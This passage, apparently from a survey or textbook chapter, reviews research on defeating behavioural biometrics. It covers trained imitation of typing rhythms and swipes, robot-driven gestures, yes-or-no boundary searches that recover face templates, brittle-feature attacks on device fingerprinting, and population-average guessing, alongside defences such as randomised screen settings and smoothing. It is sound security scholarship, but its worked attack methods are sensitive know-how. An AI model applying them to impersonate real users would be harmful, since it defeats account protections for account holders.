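Tey and colleagues tested whether people can learn another person's typing rhythm. Each of 84 participants practised imitating one of ten victims. The study used two eight-character passwords, an easy one that required little finger movement and a hard one that mixed capital and small letters with a number and punctuation. After every attempt, a program displayed a score and marked the timings that were furthest from the victim's.

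In the first training session, which lasted 30 to 45 minutes, the participants had only the victim's average timings. The researchers then measured how often a system based on the scaled Manhattan distance would have accepted them.

| Attempts counted | Easy password accepted | Hard password accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts before training | 24% | 20% |
| All attempts during training | 47% | 29% |
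| Best 20 consecutive attempts during training | 63% | 42% |

Tey and colleagues emphasise the last row, arguing that the earlier attempts include experiments and mistakes. But choosing each person's best run also selects for luck, and the "before" figures weren't selected that way. An attacker's chance of success on the next attempt probably lies between the last two rows. With all attempts counted, the improvement on the hard password was not statistically significant.

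Of the 84 participants, 56 improved with training, 12 stayed the same and 16 got worse, even when the researchers counted only their best runs. One reason is that the score they saw on the screen differed from the one the system used. The system divides each error by the victim's usual variation. Participants did not know that variation, so they could work hard on timings that mattered little. An attacker with few recordings would face the same problem. Ten samples were enough to estimate the victim's average to within 10% of its true value about 74% of the time, but the victim's variation only 21% of the time.

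The researchers then picked 14 participants who had done well and seemed keen, and gave them another practice session. In a final session, the participants also learned how much each timing counted, could earn bonuses and had up to two hours. The system accepted 99% of the attempts in their best runs. This is strong evidence that some people can imitate how someone else types a short password almost perfectly, although it does not show how often a typical attacker would succeed.

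A stricter threshold would not have protected the system from trained attackers. For one victim, the original threshold gave an equal error rate of 20%, and two of them got in every time. When the researchers tightened the threshold until it rejected the victim as often as it accepted these two attackers, both error rates were 70%.

Practice also reduced the unsteadiness in imitators' typing that protects consistent users. The participants' consistency, which the researchers defined as the inverse of the average spread of their timings, rose by more than half during training. Their consistency before training did not predict their success. In an earlier experiment with 21 people, Rundhaug found that feedback brought imitators only 9.7% closer to their victims, and concluded that such attacks were difficult. The later results make that conclusion hard to defend, at least for a short password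 whose rhythm the attacker knows.

### Imitating phone typing

The participants in that study practised and attacked on the same kind of screen. Attacking a phone is harder, because the attacker may train on one phone and then have to perform on the victim's without feedback. Khan and colleagues tested this with recordings of 18 people typing three passwords. Their system ordinarily accepted about 1% of other people's attempts and 89% of the owner's.

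Ten attackers first trained on their own. In 23 of 30 cases they learned to pass six times in a row on the training phone, but only two of those 23 attacks worked on the first attempt on the victim's phone. Another 14 worked by the third, with more practice allowed between attempts. The attackers' timing and aim became less accurate once the feedback stopped.

The researchers then gave the attackers cues during the attack itself, either on a second phone's screen or through sounds and marks on the victim's screen. The 30 attackers succeeded in 312 of 360 attacks, or 87%. Most successes came on the first attempt, and training usually took less than five minutes. Only eight of the attackers had taken part in the earlier test, so previous practice cannot explain the whole improvement.

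With the cues, the attackers' hold times were on average within 10 to 14 milliseconds of the target, and their gaps between keys were within 16 to 23 milliseconds. These errors did not stop them, partly because the system accepted a password if at least 60% of its letter pairs passed. On more complex passwords, ten attackers succeeded 68% of the time.

Khan and colleagues also tried a slightly stricter threshold, which lowered the average false positive rate from 1% to 0.9%. The system then accepted 84% of the owners' attempts. Ten attackers who trained against this setting still succeeded in 17 of 20 attacks on one password. The researchers considered an even stricter threshold impractical, because the system would have rejected its owner 27% of the time.

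When 13 participants retried 19 of the attacks they had failed, they succeeded in only seven. Faster typists did better than slower ones. These differences would give little protection if the attacker could choose the most talented imitator from a group.

### Swipes, by hand and by robot

People imitated swipes at least as well as typing, contrary to what Gong and colleagues expected. Khan and colleagues attacked a system that uses 31 features and judges eight swipes at a time. At the settings used, it had a false positive rate of 4% and a false reject rate of 20%. In their earlier study, with 32 attackers, people who only watched the victim succeeded in 75% of attacks, and people who practised with feedback succeeded in 81%. In the later study, 15 untrained people who could see a moving marker for each swipe succeeded in 89 of 90 attacks, with up to three attempts of eight swipes each.

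The linked features were less of an obstacle than they seemed because the attackers did not adjust them one by one. If a finger follows the right path with the right speed and pressure, all the features come out right together. Swipes are also slower than keystrokes, which helps explain why watching was enough to copy swipes, although it is a poor way to copy typing. In one public dataset the average swipe lasts 783 milliseconds, long enough to follow by eye, whereas a typist's rhythm depends on differences of tens of milliseconds.

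An attacker can use a robot to make the physical movements. In 2013, Serwadda and Phoha programmed a Lego robot to swipe on a phone using movements typical of a large population. Khan and colleagues report that this attack raised the equal error rate (EER) from 5% to 50%, which is no better than chance. The attack worked less well on people with unusual swipes, who made up about 20% to 40% of users according to Gong and colleagues.

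In *On humanoid robots imitating human touch gestures on the smart phone*, Poudel, Serwadda and Phoha (2015) went on to train a humanoid robot to match one particular user's gestures. They report that it moves precisely, adapts easily to different touchscreen devices and needs little human involvement. A robot like this could also threaten users whose swipes are unusual, if the attacker has recordings of those swipes.

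### Changing the screen settings

Gong and colleagues tried to make old recordings useless by changing how the phone responds to a swipe. At a vertical setting of 0.8, for instance, an app treats a finger movement of one centimetre as 0.8 centimetres. The user sees the page move less than expected and swipes further to compensate. Taps do not change, because the setting does not affect the first point of a touch.

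During enrolment, the system records the user's swipes under several settings and trains a separate classifier for each. Each classifier learns to accept the user's swipes under its own setting and to reject other people's swipes and the user's own swipes under other settings. After enrolment, the system picks a setting at random for each period of use. An attacker who replays a recording from a different setting produces swipes of the wrong length, even if they are otherwise a perfect copy.

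The researchers recorded 25 people playing two picture games with five settings in each direction, from 0.8 to 1.2. The setting changed every 30 seconds, and nobody reported anything abnormal. The table gives the EER for single swipes. An attacker with "the owner's swipes" has recordings from all five settings.

| Screen setting | Horizontal, other people's swipes | Horizontal, the owner's swipes | Vertical, other people's swipes | Vertical, the owner's swipes |
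|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and known to the attacker | 6–11% | 50% | 11–17% | 50% |
| Fixed but secret | 7% | 44% | 12% | 45% |
| Changes at random | 4% | 32% | 8% | 33% |

Keeping a fixed setting secret helped only a little. Most of the benefit came from changing the setting and training the classifiers to tell the settings apart.

The 50% figures follow from the test's design. The researchers used the same recorded swipes as both the genuine attempts and the forgeries, so no classifier could have told them apart. They did not use a robot, which would have copied the swipes less exactly.

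The defence is still weak against the owner's recordings. The 32% EER for horizontal swipes averages over all combinations of settings, and in one case out of five the attacker happens to replay a recording made with the matching setting. When the settings do not match, the average EER is still about 27%. More settings would make chance matches rarer, but mismatched recordings would still work fairly often. Settings further apart are easier to distinguish, but users may be more likely to notice them.

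At the threshold that gives an EER of 32%, the system would also reject about a third of the owner's swipes, so it could not sensibly act on a single swipe. An attacker could also keep replaying recordings from one setting until the phone happened to use that setting, which would take five periods on average. Gong and colleagues suggest asking for a PIN as soon as the touches look suspicious.

A robot with a camera might work out the setting by comparing its finger's movement with the page's. In 2016 the researchers considered such robots difficult to obtain and did not test them. They also did not test human imitators, who might adapt to a new setting as unconsciously as the owner does. Malicious software with full control of the phone could read the setting directly, so the defence does not protect against it.

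### Choosing movements that are hard to copy

Qin and colleagues change which parts of the behaviour the authenticator uses, without changing the device. Their filter for mouse movements builds on feature attribution, a family of methods for explaining how much each part of an input contributed to a model's decision. For each login, the filter chooses a few of the ten movements and replaces the rest with values from the training data, so that only the chosen movements can affect the authenticator's decision.

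Training pushes the filter to select movements that identify the user on their own and to leave little useful information in the rest. A further penalty for accepting generated attack samples with simulated copying errors pushes it towards steadier movements.

The researchers compared this with two established defences. Adversarial training adds correctly labelled attack samples to the training data. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the first network's scores, which makes it less sensitive to small changes in the input. The table gives results for filters that keep five movements, against an attacker who knows which five.

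| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary samples | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 4.8% |
| Defensive distillation | 89.6% | 11.8% |
| Adversarial training | 87.6% | 19.5% |
| Filter without the additional penalty | 85.2% | 24.5% |
| Filter with the additional penalty | 85.1% | 28.4% |

The full filter caught the most attacks, but its advantage over adversarial training was not statistically significant. Its detection rate also varied between users, from 97% of attacks on one person to none on three others.

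For 14 of the 18 users, the filter caught the same share of attacks with or without the additional penalty, and two users accounted for nearly all of the average improvement. This defence can help someone whose most distinctive movements are also their steadiest, but many people apparently have no such movements.

The defence also depends on human attackers making errors. Selecting steadier movements should help much less against injected input, because software can submit a movement exactly as designed and stay within even a narrow tolerance.

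### Checking that a live person is present

Faces and voices are hard to alter but easy to copy, because photographs and recordings of many people are public. People also leave fingerprints on things they touch, and Gong and colleagues describe how someone can photograph a print, make a mould from it and cast a false finger in wood glue.

Face and fingerprint systems therefore often include a liveness check, which tests whether the sample comes from a living person in front of the sensor. One approach for faces, which Khan and colleagues cite, examines how the image moves, since a flat photograph and a solid head move differently. At an entrance, a guard can also make sure that nobody holds up a photograph. A voice system can require a newly chosen phrase, which an old recording will not contain, although synthetic speech weakens this test.

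Khan and colleagues argue that behaviour has no liveness check to fall back on, so its security depends on being hard to imitate. This is right about human imitators, because a person who has learned Anna's typing is alive and present and would pass any liveness check. But a reliable check would still stop robots and injected input, the attacks that best avoid human unsteadiness.

Changing the screen settings is the nearest equivalent among these defences, because the system changes the conditions and tests whether the new behaviour fits. A typing system could similarly ask for a word the attacker has never recorded, but this may not be enough. Khan and colleagues gave ten attackers recordings of victims typing "money" and "banker", and had them assemble the rhythm of "monkey" from the letter pairs. With audio and visual cues, 18 of 20 attacks succeeded within three attempts. An attacker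 with enough recordings of a victim's ordinary typing could probably prepare for most new words.

More sensors can make imitation harder. To counter programs that mimic typing rhythm, *Multimodal User Authentication via Keystroke-Triggered Fusion of Glove-Based Finger Pressure* (2026) adds measurements of finger pressure and hand movement from a glove. Its review of earlier work describes keyboards that measure the force of each keystroke, but such special hardware is hard to move from a desktop to a laptop. Extra measurements help against injected input only if the attacker cannot inject them too.

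AI agents that operate a computer for someone make it less clear who is present. If an agent sends clicks and key presses through software, its timing will probably not match the owner's, so a behavioural system may reject it even though the owner authorised it. Malicious software that replays the owner's recorded rhythm may pass. Timing alone cannot reliably separate people from programs, because a program can choose its timing.

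A keyboard or touchscreen could instead sign its readings with a key held in secure hardware. The signature would be exact and hard to change, unlike the user's behaviour, which is inexact and can be changed. It would show that the readings came from the physical device, so software could no longer invent them. It would not show whether the owner, an imitator or a robot was touching the device.

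## Brittle features: searching with yes-or-no answers

Software that can submit any timings still has to find out which ones the system accepts. If the system answers only yes or no, each query gives the software at most one bit of information, but it can use each answer to choose the next query.

### What a yes or no reveals

The most useful answers come from near the decision boundary, the surface that separates accepted vectors from rejected ones. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that the decision usually changes only when an input crosses this boundary, so a search elsewhere keeps getting the same answer. The paper includes biometric recognisers among the systems that often reveal only a decision.

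Suppose an attacker knows that a system accepts a hold time of 100 milliseconds and rejects 200. Trying 150 shows which half of the gap contains the boundary, and each further query halves the remaining gap. After seven queries, the attacker knows the boundary to within a millisecond.

An attacker who finds both ends of a feature's accepted range can also work out the user's average for that feature without recording the user. Under the scaled Manhattan distance, the accepted values lie symmetrically around that average if the other features stay fixed. If the system accepts hold times for "c" from 60 to 120 milliseconds, Anna's average must be 90.

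Rahimi and colleagues applied the same idea to faces. Their attacker submits embeddings directly to a system that accepts any embedding within a fixed distance of the user's stored template. In geometric terms, the acceptance region is a ball with the template at its centre. The attacker first tries other people's faces until one passes, then moves away from that point in random directions and finds the boundary in each by repeated halving. If *q*₁ and *q*₂ are two boundary points and *f* is the template, both are equally far from *f*, so

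2(*q*₂ − *q*₁) · *f* = |*q*₂|² − |*q*₁|²

This is a linear equation in the unknown template, and it no longer contains the threshold. Just as three boundary points determine the centre of a circle, 513 determine the centre of a ball in 512 dimensions. Each boundary point takes about 20 queries to find, and the first match takes 100 or 1,000 on average, so the whole search takes between 10,000 and 11,500 queries.

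The researchers tried this on 300 people from each of two face datasets, with two recognition networks. They also adapted the method to systems that compare the angle between embeddings. In every setting, they recovered at least 97.6% of the templates with an error below 1% of the system's threshold. Simply averaging the faces of other people whom the system wrongly accepted almost never came that close.

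Hiding the similarity score makes the search take many more queries. With scores, the best method needed about 50, compared with more than 10,000 for yes-or-no answers. But when the researchers used a face-generating network to rule out templates that no real face would produce, the yes-or-no attack needed only about 2,000 queries.

As soon as the first face passes by chance, the attacker has fooled the system. The attacker then uses the remaining queries to build a copy of the victim's template, which they can use elsewhere. In *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026) generated face images from templates recovered this way. Depending on the network and threshold, 34% to 80% of the images passed a system that used a different network and a different photograph of the victim.

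Limiting the total number of attempts would hinder such a search. A limit on consecutive failures, like NIST's, may hinder it less, because a search along the boundary produces acceptances as well as rejections.

### Starting from one's own account

An attacker who has an account can start with a sample that the system accepts as theirs. *Brittle Features of Device Authentication* (Garcia, Chhotaray and colleagues, 2021) describes two attacks that start this way. The attacker alters the sample until the system no longer accepts it under their own name, then submits it under other users' names.

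This works best when the system runs an identification model internally. Suppose it picks the user with the closest average hold time, and the averages are 100 milliseconds for Anna, 130 for Ben and 170 for Carla. Ben starts at 130 and changes his timing. Below 115 milliseconds, the system rejects him as Ben but would accept him as Anna. Above 150, it would accept him as Carla. Each user's range borders another's, so a timing just outside one user's range falls within someone else's.

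A system that also required a close match would leave gaps between users' regions. If it accepted only timings within 10 milliseconds of the claimed user's average, Ben could infer from a rejection at 115 milliseconds that he had left his own region, but not that he had entered anyone else's.

Rejections in the first stage happen on the attacker's own account, so they don't alert a victim or count towards a victim's lockout.

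The two attacks differ in how they alter the sample. Undirected search changes a few randomly chosen features by random amounts, then increases the changes until the system rejects the sample. The attacker learns only that the changes were large enough to cause a rejection.

Guided search also estimates which way the boundary faces. From a point on the boundary, it makes small random changes in many directions and notes the answer to each. It then averages the changes, reversing those that led to rejection. In symbols, if *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are *k* such changes and *y* is +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, the estimate is

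(*y*₁*u*₁ + *y*₂*u*₂ + … + *y*ₖ*u*ₖ) / *k*

Suppose Ben's sample lies on the boundary at a hold time of 115 milliseconds, and also includes a flight time that the system ignores. He tries four changes:

| Change in hold time | Change in flight time | Accepted as Ben? | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 ms | −3 ms | Yes | +4, −3 |
| +3 ms | +4 ms | Yes | +3, +4 |
| −4 ms | +3 ms | No | +4, −3 |
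| −3 ms | −4 ms | No | +3, +4 |

The average is +3.5 for the hold time and +0.5 for the flight time. Four yes-or-no answers show that the hold time is almost the only feature that matters here, and that increasing it leads back into Ben's region. With hundreds of features, a good estimate takes many more queries, because the random changes in irrelevant features cancel out more slowly.

### Three systems that recognise devices

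Garcia and colleagues tested both attacks on systems that recognise devices, not people. Small differences in manufacture give even devices of the same model slightly different timings, which a classifier learns to use to tell the devices apart.

The first system measures how long a computer takes over each step when it sets up a USB connection. It trains a random forest for each computer and takes a majority vote over several samples. The second system measures the intervals between network packets. One neural network identifies the device and another identifies its type, and both results must match the claimed identity. The third system captures the probe requests that devices send to look for Wi-Fi networks, and measures how far each new sample lies from stored ones.

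The attacker owned one of the enrolled devices and knew how the system computed its features. They had no samples from the victims and saw only whether each attempt passed.

The researchers used each device to attack every other one and defined the false positive rate (FPR) as the share of attacker–victim pairs in which the attack succeeded. The usual definition concerns single samples. Here, an FPR of 40% at 500 queries means that an attacker with 500 queries impersonated 40% of the other devices on average, not that 200 queries succeeded.

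The table shows the FPR for attackers who stopped after their first success and for attackers who went on to other victims until they ran out of queries. Each figure is the average of three runs.

| System | Devices | Search | Unaltered samples | Stop at first success | 100 queries | 300 queries | 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USB timing | 9 | Undirected | 0% | 10% | 10% | 22% | 24% |
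| USB timing | 9 | Guided | 0% | 3% | 3% | 36% | 40% |
| Packet timing | 13 | Undirected | 1% | 7% | 12% | 23% | 24% |
| Packet timing | 13 | Guided | 1% | 3% | 0% | 4% | 6% |
| Wi-Fi probes | 4 | Undirected | 0% | 8% | 11% | 17% | 17% |
| Wi-Fi probes | 4 | Guided | 0% | 25% | 25% | 61% | 67% |

In the worst case for each system, the FPR therefore rose from 0% or 1% to 40% for USB timing, 24% for packet timing and 67% for Wi-Fi probes.

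FPRs for attackers who stopped early have a low maximum, so a small figure can still mean that most attackers succeeded. The USB system had nine devices, so an attacker who stopped after one success could get in as at most one of eight others, for a maximum FPR of 12.5%. Undirected search reached 10%, which means about four attackers in five got in as somebody. On the packet system, the maximum was 8.3%, and undirected search reached 7%.

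Random samples never fooled the USB system, so the successes there came from the search. On the packet system, random samples reached 7% after about four queries, mostly by impersonating the same device, while undirected search spread its successes over more victims. On the Wi-Fi system, random samples reached 25% after about eight queries, and undirected search did not match that even with 500. A search can do worse than random guessing if it queries the wrong part of the feature space.

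### How far to trust the query counts

Garcia and colleagues summarise their attacks as needing only 30 to 80 failed attempts, but guided search on the packet system took 121 on average to reach its first success. More importantly, the counts leave out the queries the researchers used to tune the attacks.

Undirected search needed 5 to 20 tuning queries, but guided search needed between 500 and 3,000. The "500-query" results for guided search therefore took between 1,000 and 3,500 queries in total. If the attacker had to stop at 500 queries including tuning, the fairest figures would be those for undirected search, 24% for USB and packet timing and 17% for Wi-Fi. An attacker might still tune slowly on their own account, or reuse the settings against many victims.

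The groups of devices were also very small. Four devices make only 12 attacker–victim pairs, so the 67% for Wi-Fi is about eight successful pairs. Having fewer devices also leaves more queries for each possible victim. If an attacker divides 500 queries evenly, each victim gets about 167 on the Wi-Fi system but only 42 on the packet system, which may explain part of the gap between the two.

Finally, the attackers could choose any victim. On the USB system, undirected search mainly impersonated three of the nine computers, and guided search added three more. Breaking into one particular account might therefore be much harder or much easier than average.

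### Brittle features

A brittle feature helps classify ordinary data but flips the decision when an attacker alters it. Garcia and colleagues used LIME to find which features had flipped decisions. LIME approximates a model around one input with a simple linear model and shows how much each feature contributes to the decision on that input.

According to this analysis, a successful sample needed to match the victim on at most five features, although the USB system used 29 and the packet system 300. For one victim on the USB system, guided search needed only four. The evidence is indirect because it comes from an approximation of the model. A stronger test would have been to change only those features and check that the system still accepted the sample.

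Changing a few features could be enough to fool a model. In a linear model, for example, the score is a weighted sum, so a large change in one heavily weighted feature can outweigh small mismatches in many others. Training gives a feature a large weight if it separates the training samples well, whether or not an attacker could change that feature on its own.

The brittle features differed between victims and between attacks, which makes them hard for a designer to find and remove. For one iPhone on the packet system, guided search exploited features near the middle of the list, while undirected search exploited features near its ends. Information gain, a common measure of how well a feature separates classes, did not predict which features the attacks exploited. Removing every feature that some attack could use might leave too few features to recognise users.

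The size of the changes also varied. The researchers compared the length of the change with the length of the original feature vector:

| System | Undirected search | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| USB timing | 169% | 8% |
| Packet timing | 255% | 66% |
| Wi-Fi probes | 2% | 94% |

A check for implausible values might catch many samples that differ from the original by more than the original's length. It would be much less likely to catch the 8% changes that guided search made on the USB system, or the 2% changes that undirected search made on the Wi-Fi system. These figures are averages, and in some cases the size of the change varies enormously from sample to sample.

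The researchers also looked for a general sign of tampering that did not depend on particular features. They measured local intrinsic dimensionality, which uses the distances to a sample's nearest neighbours to estimate how complex the data around it are. Altered samples usually scored at least as high as genuine ones, but guided search on the USB system gave mixed results. The comparison covered only 25 USB samples and 40 packet samples, so the measure may help in building future detectors but is not yet a defence.

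### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is meant to remove small pockets of inputs that the classifier accepts by accident, without identifying the features responsible. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. The classifier is also trained on noisy data so that it can handle these copies. If an attacker's input lies in a tiny pocket surrounded by inputs that the system rejects, most of its noisy copies fall outside the pocket, so the system rejects it.

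Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, who developed the version that Garcia and colleagues adapted, proved that it gives a guarantee. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise and *p* the probability that a noisy copy gets the commonest answer. With two possible answers, no change to the input shorter than

*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the decision, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If the noise is 10 milliseconds and the system rejects 90% of the copies, *R* is about 12.8 milliseconds. This limit applies to the combined change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Altering five timings by 6 milliseconds each would already exceed it.

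The guarantee therefore covers only small changes. An attacker who submits their own timings can make large ones, and undirected search changed the packet samples by more than twice their original length. Smoothing can also help against larger changes, but the only way to find out how much is to test it.

Garcia and colleagues applied smoothing to the packet-timing system and attacked it again. The FPR fell from 7% to 1% with undirected search and from 3% to 0% with guided search. These figures are for attackers who stopped after their first success, so they aren't comparable with the 24% for attackers who kept going on the original system. With undirected search, roughly one attacker in eight still got in as at least one user, compared with about five in six before smoothing.

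Smoothing protected the system but also made it reject more genuine devices. The researchers give no figure for the increase, but the original system already rejected about 17% of genuine samples. They suggest that the neural network was too simple to learn well from noisy data and that a more powerful one would do better.

They also replaced the original rule, under which the device and its type both had to match. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from replacing that rule, training on noisy data or classifying noisy copies. They did not apply smoothing to the USB or Wi-Fi system.

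For typing, the added noise would have to be large enough to cover the pockets an attacker exploits but small enough to preserve the differences between people. If Anna's hold times vary by 10 milliseconds, independent noise of the same size raises the total variation to about 14 milliseconds, which would make her harder to tell apart from others.

### From devices to people

Like the device systems, typing systems turn noisy timings into a feature vector and have to accept approximate matches, and many use the same kinds of classifier. An attacker who injects key timings through software is in much the same position as the attackers in the device study, who could submit altered samples freely. The device results are therefore good reason to worry that typing systems of this kind could be fooled in the same way.

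An attacker at a real keyboard has to type every query by hand. If their hold times vary by 15 milliseconds, the search between 100 and 200 milliseconds becomes unreliable after about three steps, when the remaining gap is 12.5 milliseconds. The answers then depend largely on chance variation in the attacker's finger movements.

Brittle features are also easier to exploit in typing than in swipes or mouse movements. A program can change how long one key is held while barely affecting other features, but moving one point of a swipe or mouse path changes many features at once.

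The second stage of the device attack does not always carry over either. A phone with one owner has no other accounts to try. If a system times each user's own password, a sample altered under one user's name will not fit another user's password, which may differ in length and which the attacker would have to know. The attack is better suited to systems where everyone types the same text, or to services that check free typing, touch or mouse movement for many users.

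In those settings, people are easier to mistake for one another than the devices were. The device systems started with an FPR of 0% or 1%, so the searches account for nearly all the successful attacks. The best desktop system in the typing contest had an equal error rate of 3.33%. At that threshold, an attacker who tried one unaltered sentence against 100 accounts would get into about three of them without any search.

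Some systems give the attacker no immediate answer. *Data-driven behavioural biometrics for continuous and adaptive user verification* (2021), a study of phones and smartwatches, argues that query attacks on a remote authentication server are unrealistic because the attacker would not see its decision. This is a good objection when the server adds the result to a fraud score without revealing it. It is weaker when the attacker can see the result. A login has to reveal its decision, and a system that checks users continuously reveals a rejection if it ends the session or prompts for a password, though each answer may take minutes.

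In the closest test on behavioural data, *Model Inversion for Impersonation in Behavioral Authentication Systems* (Islam and Safavi-Naini, 2021), the targets were neural networks that recognised people by their swipes or by how they drew a circle. Each query returned the most likely user and the network's confidence in that match, which gave the attacker more information than a yes or no. The attack used swipes or circles from people who were not enrolled.

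The attacker first built a substitute model to estimate the confidence values that the system had kept hidden. They then trained a second network to do the reverse of recognition, generating behaviour from confidence values. To make the forgery, they used this network to generate a sample that the system would almost certainly assign to the victim. This worked against about 45% of users of the swipe system and 30% of users of the circle system. An attacker can therefore extract a user's behaviour from a model by querying it, but this attack relied on information that a decision-only system would withhold.

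Recent work on typing and touch deals mainly with threats other than boundary search. *LABBA* lists attacks that, like such a search, generate patterns close to the acceptance threshold. *BioMoTouch* reports that fewer than 0.90% of attacks succeeded when attackers used artificial replicas, mimicry or the victim's own finger. A system can resist all of these and still have pockets of wrongly accepted inputs that a program could find through repeated attempts.

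*On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (2026) forged typing rhythms without any boundary search. It targeted systems that use typing rhythm to judge whether someone composed a text or copied it from an AI. The forgeries passed every time at the usual threshold, whereas earlier attacks on identity checks succeeded about 60% of the time. According to the paper, this is because one person's composing and copying rhythms are much more alike than two people's rhythms. Identity checks are therefore harder to fool, but an attacker who already knows what realistic timings look like may need few queries or none.

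*Adversarial attacks against mouse- and keyboard-based biometric authentication* (López, Solano and colleagues, 2023) compared general-purpose attacks on machine learning with a simpler method that reuses recordings of legitimate input. Attacks that drew on knowledge of typing and mouse behaviour worked against a wider range of classifiers and were harder to defend against. An attacker with good recordings may therefore have little reason to search for brittle features.

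## Imitating behaviour with population data and generative models

An attacker who knows how people generally type can replace much of a boundary search with a few well-chosen guesses. *K-means++ vs. Behavioral Biometrics* (Negi, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) starts from the idea that each person's typing style belongs to a family of similar styles. If there are only a few families, an attacker can try a typical rhythm from each without needing a recording of the victim.

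### Three typing rhythms

Suppose nine people type the same text, and the system measures one hold time and one flight time for each. It accepts a sample if the hold time is within 15 milliseconds of the user's average and the flight time is within 25. The table gives each user's averages in milliseconds, with the hold time first.

| Rhythm | Users' averages | Users who match the overall average, (105, 118) | Users who match a guess for their group |
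|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | (72, 35), (80, 45), (85, 30) | None | Guess (80, 40): all three |
| Medium | (100, 105), (108, 95), (95, 118) | All three | Guess (100, 100): all three |
| Slow | (135, 190), (150, 205), (118, 240) | None | Guess (140, 200): two |

The average of all nine users gets the attacker into three accounts, and slightly altered versions of it would mostly open the same three. One guess for each group opens eight accounts, all except that of the last user, whose rhythm is unusual even for a slow typist.

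An attacker who knew nothing about how people type would need about 20 guesses to cover every hold time from 60 to 160 milliseconds and every flight time from 0 to 250 milliseconds. Each added feature multiplies the number of guesses needed, but it doesn't necessarily multiply the number of common typing rhythms.

To test the idea, Negi and colleagues sorted recordings of 51 people typing the same password into groups. Using more than about ten groups brought the recordings little closer to the centres of their groups. This is weak evidence for ten distinct rhythms, because the distance levels off similarly in data with no groups. But the attack can work even without distinct groups, whenever the system's tolerance is wide compared with the differences between people.

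The overall average is a better guess than it might seem. For one feature, let *b*² be the variance of users' averages around the population average, and *w*² the variance of one person's samples around their own average. The expected squared distance from a user's average is then

- *w*² for the user's own sample
- 2*b*² + *w*² for a stranger's sample
- *b*² for the population average.

The population average is closer to the typical user's usual typing than a stranger's sample is, because averaging removes individual habits and noise. If people differ from the average by less than their own typing varies from sample to sample, the average is even closer than a new sample from the user.

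### Guessing with other people's typing

Negi and colleagues tested two versions of an attack. In both, the attacker knows the victim's username and password, perhaps from a leak at another website, and can submit keystrokes with chosen timings.

In the targeted version, the attacker collects recordings of many other people typing the victim's password. The first guess is the average of these recordings. Each later guess is one of the recordings, chosen at random with probability

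*P*(*x*) = *D*(*x*)² / (sum of *D*² over all the recordings)

where *D*(*x*) is the distance from recording *x* to the nearest earlier guess. In the example, after a first guess of (105, 118), a recording at (80, 45) is about 31 times as likely to come next as one at (100, 105). A failed guess suggests that the victim types differently, so the rule favours something far away. It comes from K-means++, a standard method of choosing starting points when sorting data into groups.

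The untargeted version needs no recordings of the password. The attacker learns how long people hold each key and how long they take between each pair of keys from other words that contain the same pairs, such as "mutter" and "mumble" for "mustang". The attacker then combines these timings into thousands of artificial recordings of the password and chooses among them by the same rule.

Besides the recordings of 51 people, the researchers collected typing from nearly 600 crowd workers, who typed five common passwords 100 times each. They tested nine detectors with equal error rates (EERs) between 6.7% and 13.7%. Six were one-class detectors, trained only on the user's own samples, and the other three were also trained on other people's. The researchers compared their attacks with an older attack, MasterKey, which also starts from the average but then changes it gradually.

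The table gives the share of crowd workers whose detector accepted at least one guess.

| Detector | MasterKey, 10 tries | Targeted, 1 try | Targeted, 10 tries | Targeted, 50 tries | Untargeted, 10 tries | Untargeted, 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six one-class detectors | 32–45% | 27–32% | 52–63% | 82–90% | 37–53% | 57–74% |
| Random forest | 12% | 2% | 41% | 78% | 31% | 56% |
| Neural network | 20% | 1% | 49% | 87% | 54% | 82% |
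| Nearest neighbour | 34% | 9% | 55% | 94% | 54% | 81% |

In their summary, Negi and colleagues report that the targeted attack compromised 40% to 70% of users within ten tries and the untargeted one 30% to 50%. The targeted attack's results varied more on the smaller dataset, from 31% to 84% depending on the detector.

The first guess opened more than a quarter of the accounts protected by one-class detectors, although those detectors had EERs of only about 10% to 14%. This fits the calculation above, in which the average is closer to most users than a real stranger is. Detectors that were also trained on other people's typing rejected the average almost every time, but they had lost most of their advantage by the fiftieth guess. They are also harder to build, because a service rarely has samples of other people typing a customer's password.

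It is less clear how much choosing the guesses cleverly contributed. At a false positive rate (FPR) of 10%, ten independent attempts would open 65% of accounts if all accounts were equally easy to enter. Some accounts are harder to enter than others, so ten randomly chosen recordings would open fewer than 65%, but possibly not many fewer than the targeted attack did. Negi and colleagues did not compare the two. Much of the danger may come simply from trying a different person's rhythm each time.

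Stricter thresholds gave only limited protection. When the researchers set a Manhattan-distance detector to reject half of the user's own samples, too many for everyday logins, the targeted attack still got into nearly half of the accounts within ten tries.

The targeted attack also worked on swipes, using data from 98 people with 11 features per swipe, such as duration, length, pressure and the angle of the phone.

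| Swipe detector | EER | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 6.9% | 3% | 42% | 79% |
| Gaussian mixture (one-class) | 12% | 3% | 33% | 72% |

This time the average was a poor first guess, even against the one-class detector. The calculation predicts this if these features differ more between people than they vary within one person's behaviour.

Negi and colleagues submitted the feature vectors directly. A real attacker would have to feed false readings to the phone's sensors or build a robot arm, so the researchers consider swipes safer than typing for now.

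### Forging one person's mouse movements

An attacker who has recordings of the victim can imitate that person instead of people in general. *Adversarial Attacks on Remote User Authentication Using Behavioural Mouse Dynamics* (Tan, Iacovazzi and colleagues, 2019) considers an attacker whose malware records the victim's mouse activity. The authentication model runs on a remote server, and the attacker can neither query it nor see its decisions.

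The researchers forged mouse paths in three ways:

- **Statistics:** a program picked a starting point and a series of steps at random, according to how often the victim had made each.
- **Imitation:** a recurrent neural network learned to predict the victim's next cursor position from the earlier ones, and then generated new paths.
- **Substitute model:** the attacker trained their own classifier to distinguish the victim from other people, then altered an existing path little by little until this classifier accepted it.

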